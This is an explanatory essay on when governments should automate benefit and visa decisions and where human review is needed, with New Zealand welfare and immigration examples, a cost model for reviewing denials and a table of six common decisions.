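
Requiring a person to decide approvals as well as refusals can delay benefits. In Norway, software alone grants most parental benefits. If the American food aid rule applied there, an employee would have to decide each of those claims, and parents would wait longer because of a review that mainly protects the government's money. Due process does not delay approvals in this way, because a person who receives a benefit has lost nothing.

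Approvals still need some legal protection, since an agency may later disown them. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive interest if he paid a stated sum. He paid it, and the tax office then asked for the interest. Two of the three Federal Court judges held that nobody had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive the interest, so there was no decision for the taxpayer to rely on.

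## Which decisions should be automated, and where is human review needed?

Even the stricter of these laws leave governments a lot of choice about what to automate. In late May 2026, New Zealand's Parliament gave the Ministry of Social Development (MSD) broad power to approve automated systems to "make any decision" under the provisions it specifies, according to 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026). Otago Daily Times' *Using AI for benefit decisions a 'no-brainer'* (2026) reports that officials called the use of such tools a "no-brainer" when defending it to a parliamentary committee. CCS Disability Action, a large disability organisation, argues nearly the opposite in *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026).

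Two other positions lie between these. In one, software approves claims but sends every possible denial to a person. In the other, agencies automate nothing until the software has made fewer mistakes than the process it replaces.

### Automate every decision that follows a rule

A decision is rule-bound if clear criteria, applied to known facts, leave only one answer. *Modernising our processes*, from Work and Income, the MSD service that pays benefits, gives the example of re-granting an unemployment benefit when the claimant meets all the criteria. A clerk who makes that decision by hand exercises no judgment and adds a delay and a chance of typing errors.

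Automation can save a lot of staff time. Software grants New Zealand's Winter Energy Payment to more than 900,000 people. The Ministry of Social Development's *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system* (2025) estimates that granting it by hand would take about 600 full-time staff eight weeks, or roughly 12 minutes a person. People would get their heating money late, and those staff would have no time to help anyone with a complicated problem.

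Technology programmes do not always save as much as forecast. IT Brief's *'Flawed assumptions' behind Immigration NZ's bungling of tech upgrade* (2026) reports that New Zealand's immigration service overstated the savings from its new technology programme by NZ$134 million. The programme would now cost more than it saves, and the service has paused it.

A more basic difficulty is that governments can turn a matter of judgment into a rule. The Ministry of Social Development (MSD)'s *Updating automated decision making use in MSD processes* says the changes will not extend automation to decisions involving discretion. But MSD was already using software to start reviews, and to suspend and cancel payments when people did not reply, under powers that left those decisions to officials' discretion. Its preferred solution was for Parliament to make the reviews compulsory. The rule "Stop the payment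 if no reply arrives by the review date" is as clear as an age limit, but a program can apply it correctly and still cut off someone who qualifies.

### Automate approvals and send possible denials to a person

Nowak's aid allocation system follows this rule, and Norway's sickness benefit already works in much the same way.

The main argument, as for automatic enrolment, is that a wrongful denial usually does more harm than a wrongful approval. The rule also lets caseworkers concentrate on the applications that software can't safely approve. If software can safely approve 80,000 of 100,000 applications, caseworkers can spend five times as long on each of the others.

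Requiring an employee to make every refusal changes the agency's incentives, because refusals then take staff time and automated approvals do not. The agency can't clear a backlog by letting software turn people away, but it could leave doubtful cases in the queue, so the rule needs a deadline for the employee's decision.

### Keep a person in every decision that matters

Forms cannot capture some facts about a claimant's circumstances. CCS Disability Action describes a man who spent about a year trying to stop MSD from sending automated notices about work to his wife, who has young-onset dementia. Staff agreed that the system was automated and hard to interrupt. Fluctuating conditions cause similar problems, because a claimant's answer on a good day may be true but misleading.

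A person can also listen to an argument. When New Zealand was preparing to automate parts of its visa process, the immigration lawyer Aaron Martin asked how applicants could persuade anyone of their case if a formula had decided it, according to *Visa application software needs clear oversight* (2022) by RNZ, the country's public broadcaster.

Distrust of the agency's motives is another reason. The governing National Party's statement *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026) says the new law does not change eligibility settings. CCS Disability Action replies that a system designed to spend less will tend towards refusing people. Both claims can be true, because spending can fall under unchanged eligibility rules if more people miss a deadline. MSD's forecast of savings includes an increase in suspensions and cancellations.

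CCS Disability Action wants no automated decisions on disability-related payments until the Law Commission has finished reviewing government automation and Parliament has put safeguards into law, a narrower demand than its title suggests. Requiring a person to be involved in every consequential decision would also cover the Winter Energy Payment and delay it.

Requiring human review can also produce reviews too short to be useful. MSD processed more than 400,000 medical certificates for one benefit in a year. Checking each one properly would take about 80 full-time staff, at 20 minutes per certificate.

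### Automate nothing until it beats the existing process

Caseworkers make mistakes too, so it seems fair to judge them and the software by the same measure. Togo's Novissi programme, which used mobile phone data to choose poor households for cash payments, shows why the comparison matters. Nowak reports that in rural areas it missed 53 percent of those it was meant to reach. The government's realistic alternative, choosing by district, would have missed 55 to 67 percent. A detailed household survey might have missed only about 37 percent, but it required a national register that Togo did not have.

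*About MSD's Automated Decision-Making Standard*, from New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development, requires staff to assess accuracy before automating a decision, to avoid, as far as possible, denying people what they are due. But the standard sets no maximum error rate and does not require the software to do better than staff.

Comparing the error rates of caseworkers and software takes substantial but feasible work. Suppose caseworkers get 8 percent of decisions wrong and the software gets 5 percent wrong. The agency would need to recheck about 1,050 random decisions from each process to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level. At half an hour per decision, rechecking all 2,100 or so would take one person about seven months.

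An overall comparison of errors can still mislead. Software could cut total errors by preventing many small overpayments while wrongly ending more people's benefits. It could also make fewer errors on average but more for disabled applicants. The agency would have to compare wrongful denials separately from other errors, and for each large group. Meanwhile, people would still face the old process, which in some American states means waiting months for a decision.

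### A simple model of what a review is worth

The case for sending a proposed denial to a person depends partly on how often the review would help. As an illustration, a review pays for itself if

*q* × *d* × *L* > *r*

where *q* is the chance that the proposed denial is wrong, *d* is the share of wrong denials that the reviewer catches, *L* is the loss to a person wrongly denied and *r* is the cost of the review. This is the comparison behind the *Mathews* case, with the reviewer's skill as a separate term.

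Suppose 3 percent of proposed denials are wrong, each wrong denial would cost the person $2,000, and a review costs $30. If reviewers catch 60 percent of the errors, each review prevents an average loss of 0.03 × 0.6 × $2,000, or $36, so it is worth the cost. If they catch only 20 percent, the average loss prevented falls to $12, which is less than the review costs. Reviewers must catch 50 percent of the errors for review to break even.

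When an error causes a larger loss, review can be worthwhile even if it catches fewer errors. If a wrongful cut-off leads to an eviction and costs the person $10,000, a reviewer need catch only 10 percent of the errors for review to be worthwhile. In Michigan, 85 percent of automated fraud findings were false, and a false finding could cost a person $15,000. Even a reviewer who caught one in a hundred of these errors would have prevented about $127 of loss per case. But with so many false findings, the agency should have switched the software off rather than hired reviewers.

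An agency can use the formula only if it has measured *q* and *d*. It can measure *d* by planting errors. Measuring *q* requires thoroughly checking a random sample of proposed denials, including by contacting the people concerned.

### What the formula leaves out

Reviewers also make new mistakes. If they overturn 1 percent of the correct denials, and each of these people receives $2,000 without qualifying, the wrongful payments cost 0.97 × 0.01 × $2,000, or about $19 per review. The good reviewer's net benefit then drops from $36 to $17, less than the $30 cost of the review. But many people would say that paying someone $2,000 too much is less serious than leaving a poor family $2,000 short. If a wrongful payment counts for a quarter as much, the net benefit is about $31, slightly more than the review costs.

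The delay caused by human review can matter more than the reviewer's wages. If an agency keeps paying $100 a week during a two-week review, it spends $200 on each of the 97 percent of cut-offs that were correct. It can avoid most of this expense by doing the review during the notice period that the law often requires. When the review is of a new application, the delay harms the applicant, who doesn't receive the benefit until somebody reviews the case.

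The formula also gives the least protection to people with small benefits. If $200 is at stake, a perfect reviewer prevents only $6 of loss on average, but the $200 may be a family's food budget for the month. A right to a hearing, like the one in *Goldberg*, does not depend on the odds of winning.

The formula's most important omission is that one fault can affect thousands of people. It treats each error as separate, so it understates the value of a reviewer who notices a pattern and gets the program fixed. Suppose the software proposes 10,000 denials a month, and a single fault makes 300 of them wrong. Reviewing all 10,000 would cost $300,000. Reviewing a random sample of 500 would cost $15,000, and even reviewers who catch 20 percent of errors would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the faulty cases. If someone then traced that case to its cause, the agency could correct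 all 300.

Reviewers who catch too few errors to justify checking every file can still be worth paying to check a sample. The sample will not help a person who was wrongly denied for a reason that affects nobody else. It also will not expose a fault that reviewers cannot recognise, such as a misreading of the law that they share with the programmers.

### New Zealand's accidental approvals

New Zealand's visa service is an example of the approve-only rule outside welfare. In 2022 Jeannie Melville, a manager at Immigration New Zealand, told RNZ that an officer would look at every application and that the system could not decline a visa automatically. When Cabinet later approved a NZ$336 million technology programme, the plan was for software to approve visas and staff to make all refusals.

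The software began approving some visas earlier than intended. News Wire's *Immigration NZ software approved visas without human checks* (2026), an AI-written summary of RNZ's reporting, says that a fault let an automated process run more than once on an application and skip the officer's assessment. Staff noticed one such visa, and a search then found 32 visitor visas from the previous three years and 23 approvals of jobs that employers wanted to fill with migrants.

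Little harm seems to have followed. Advisers reviewed all 32 visas and found that 20 of the holders had travelled to New Zealand without any recorded problem. They reopened six applications because of high risk factors and recommended refusing one.

One bad approval in 32 is 3 percent, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 16 percent. Immigration New Zealand's *How we work* reports that the service approved 89 percent of more than 460,000 visitor applications in 2025–26. At that rate, officers would have turned down three or four of the 32. The difference between that number and the one bad approval could be due to chance, or to only six applications getting a second full assessment.

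The fault is more useful as an example of how approval errors stay hidden. People who wrongly lose a benefit may complain, but people who wrongly receive a visa have little reason to. Automated approvals therefore need a routine check that does not rely on complaints. In this case, a daily list of decisions with no officer's name attached would probably have revealed the problem within a day instead of after three years.

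A similar fault could break the other half of the rule by sending out refusals that no person had seen. Wilson and colleagues distinguish between a machine that acts unless someone stops it and one that waits for an instruction. An agency that promises that a person will decide every refusal needs the second design, in which the system cannot issue a refusal letter until an officer has entered a decision. A review step earlier in the process is not enough, because software can skip it.

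### When a wrongful approval hurts someone

The approve-only rule assumes that a mistaken approval does little harm. That depends on what the agency is approving.

Immigration New Zealand also uses software to approve employers who want to hire migrants. News Wire's *Immigration New Zealand approved 6,766 employers to hire migrants this year* (2026) reports that automated approvals made up 39 percent of decisions on employers in 2026. The agency says it has used the system for about two years, although reports in September said it had not yet used its power to automate decisions. Those reports may have referred only to visas.

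The software applies risk rules and sends doubtful cases to an officer. Many of the employers it approves are renewing an existing approval. Staff later check about 2,500 employers a year, and the service is confident that the automated decisions are "at least as good" as human ones. Outsiders can't easily test this claim because the service keeps most of the rules secret to stop employers from getting around them.

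If software approves a dishonest employer, a migrant worker may be harmed. RNZ's *Immigration* (2024) describes what happened when officials took a "light touch" to work visa applications. Some migrants paid up to $50,000 for a job, and some arrived to find that the job did not exist. Officials caused that failure, not software, but it shows that quick approvals can do serious harm when someone other than the applicant bears the risk. The argument for automating approvals is much weaker in such cases than it is for child benefit.

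Approvals can also take a lot of work to undo. In their memo *Automating approvals of work visa applications*, Melville and Quinn (2022) acknowledged that revoking a visa takes more resources than refusing it in the first place. They proposed that software clear an applicant's identity, health, character and risk unless it found something adverse. An officer would still review every application, but would concentrate on the parts that needed human judgment, comparing the job offer with what the employer had promised and checking the worker's skills.

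According to the memo, the service's assurance team wanted staff to check more than 2 percent of decisions at launch, to learn quickly whether the process worked. Managers kept the rate at 2 percent because it matched existing practice. This made the safeguard weak at the start, because a new system needs more checking than an old one. The agency can reduce the rate once it has results.

People who are overpaid a benefit may have to repay it. When a child in New Zealand turns 18, the Ministry of Social Development asks the parent whether the child is still in education and financially dependent. If the parent does not reply, software keeps the child on the parent's benefit until 31 December. Suppose including the child adds NZ$60 a week, and the child turned 18 in early June and left school. By the end of the year, the parent has been overpaid about NZ$1,800 because of the automatic approval,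 and will owe that money if the ministry reclaims it.

The Ministry of Social Development proposed the reverse: removing the child automatically at 18 if the parents do not reply. That would prevent the overpayment, but it would also take NZ$60 a week from parents who missed the letter and whose children are still at school. The ministry could avoid many of both errors by first checking school enrolment records, then phoning the parents of children it could not find there. Where it still has to guess, continuing the payment does less harm, as long as honest parents do not have to repay it.

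The rule gives even less protection when money is limited. Nowak's proposed system ranks households for aid under a fixed budget and never rejects any. But a household ranked too low gets nothing, and it may not receive a decision it can appeal. If approvals use up a fixed budget, a person needs to review the ranking as well as the refusals.

Automatic approval may also favour some groups. Martin, the immigration lawyer, complained that applicants' age, marital status and nationality affected their risk rating before an officer saw the file. If software instantly approves groups rated low-risk while everyone else waits weeks for an officer's decision, it can discriminate without refusing anyone. The agency should compare waiting times between groups and check how often officers approve the applications that the software didn't.

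### Sorting six common decisions

The four positions are easier to compare on particular decisions. The last column gives a reasonable default, assuming the agency has tested the software before launch and its reviewers have the time, facts and authority they need.

| Decision | Discretion | Data quality | Can the agency reverse it? | Harm if wrong | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal from complete records | None | Good if recent | Yes, from the next payment | Low if honest recipients need not repay | Software, with sample checks |
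| Address change | Very little | Good if the person reported it | Yes, if someone notices | Low at first, high if letters go astray | Software, with confirmation to the person |
| Missing document | Little in the rule, more in judging an excuse | Poor, as the document may be in the mailroom | Usually, after a gap in payment | High | Software sends reminders, a person decides on any denial |
| Disability level | High | Mixed, as conditions vary from day to day | Slowly, often after a new assessment | High | A person, with software as a guide |
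| Fraud finding | High, because it depends on intent | Poor evidence of intent | Slowly, and the accusation may do lasting damage | Very high | A person, after hearing from the claimant |
| Cut-off | Varies with the reason | Varies with the reason | The money, yes, but not an eviction | High | A person, before payment stops |

An automated address change can put someone's benefit at risk, even though it looks like the safest decision in the table. If the software takes a new address from an outdated database, the next renewal form goes to the wrong home. The agency gets no reply, and the system proposes to end the benefit, although each step followed a clear rule. The agency should therefore judge a small automated decision partly by what other programs will do with the result.

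How much discretion a decision requires is a poor guide, on its own, to whether it needs human review. When a document is missing, the rule may leave nothing to judge, since the document either arrived or did not. But the record is unreliable and the possible loss is large, so a person should look for the document and try to reach the claimant. The Ministry of Social Development's plan for yearly reviews allows for some of these problems. It would excuse people in hospital for more than 13 weeks and could give others up to 20 more working days. But people must contact the ministry to get the extra time, which is hard for someone too ill to open the letter.

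Software can end a benefit without human review when someone writes to say that they have found work and want it to stop. It can also confirm the end date. A caseworker would add little unless the message was unclear. Inferring a new job from a wage record is different because the record may belong to someone else.

### Where the four positions agree and part

Supporters of all four could accept software that renews a benefit from complete, recent records, though some would first want proof that it was accurate and others would insist on human review if the sum was large. None of the four supports an automated finding of fraud based on an unanswered letter, because deciding whether someone meant to deceive is not a matter of applying a rule, and Michigan's results would fail any test of accuracy.

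They could also agree on a proper review for anyone who challenges a decision. The Ministry of Social Development requires a person to carry out these reviews, with the power to correct the result and look beyond the automated part of the decision. That last power would help Dana, because her problem was an outdated wage record, not the calculation that followed.

People disagree most about denials that follow a clear rule, such as ending a benefit because the recipient never returned a form. Those who would automate every rule-bound decision would let the software end the benefit. Those who would let software approve claims but not deny them want a person to review the case first. Others would accept either approach, depending on the measured results.

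A trial could partly settle where human review is needed. An agency could randomly split 2,000 people who had not returned a form into two equal groups. One group would get the usual automatic closure, and an employee would telephone the other before their benefits ended. If the calls kept 80 more eligible people enrolled, and each would otherwise have lost $2,000, they would prevent $160 of loss per person called, which would easily justify $30 per call. If the calls kept only five more enrolled, they would prevent $10 of loss per person called, and the agency would do better to spend the money on clearer forms.

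No trial can settle whether people are owed a human decision even when software would be right more often. Suppose a program wrongly ended 1 percent of disability payments and caseworkers wrongly ended 3 percent. Someone who cares only about accuracy would choose the program, because it would spare 20 people in every 1,000 from wrongly losing their payments. But a person who thinks disabled people should be able to explain their lives to whoever decides would still want the caseworker. An agency could let the caseworker decide and use the program to flag doubtful cut-offs for a second look, but it would have to test whether the two together made fewer mistakes than the program alone.
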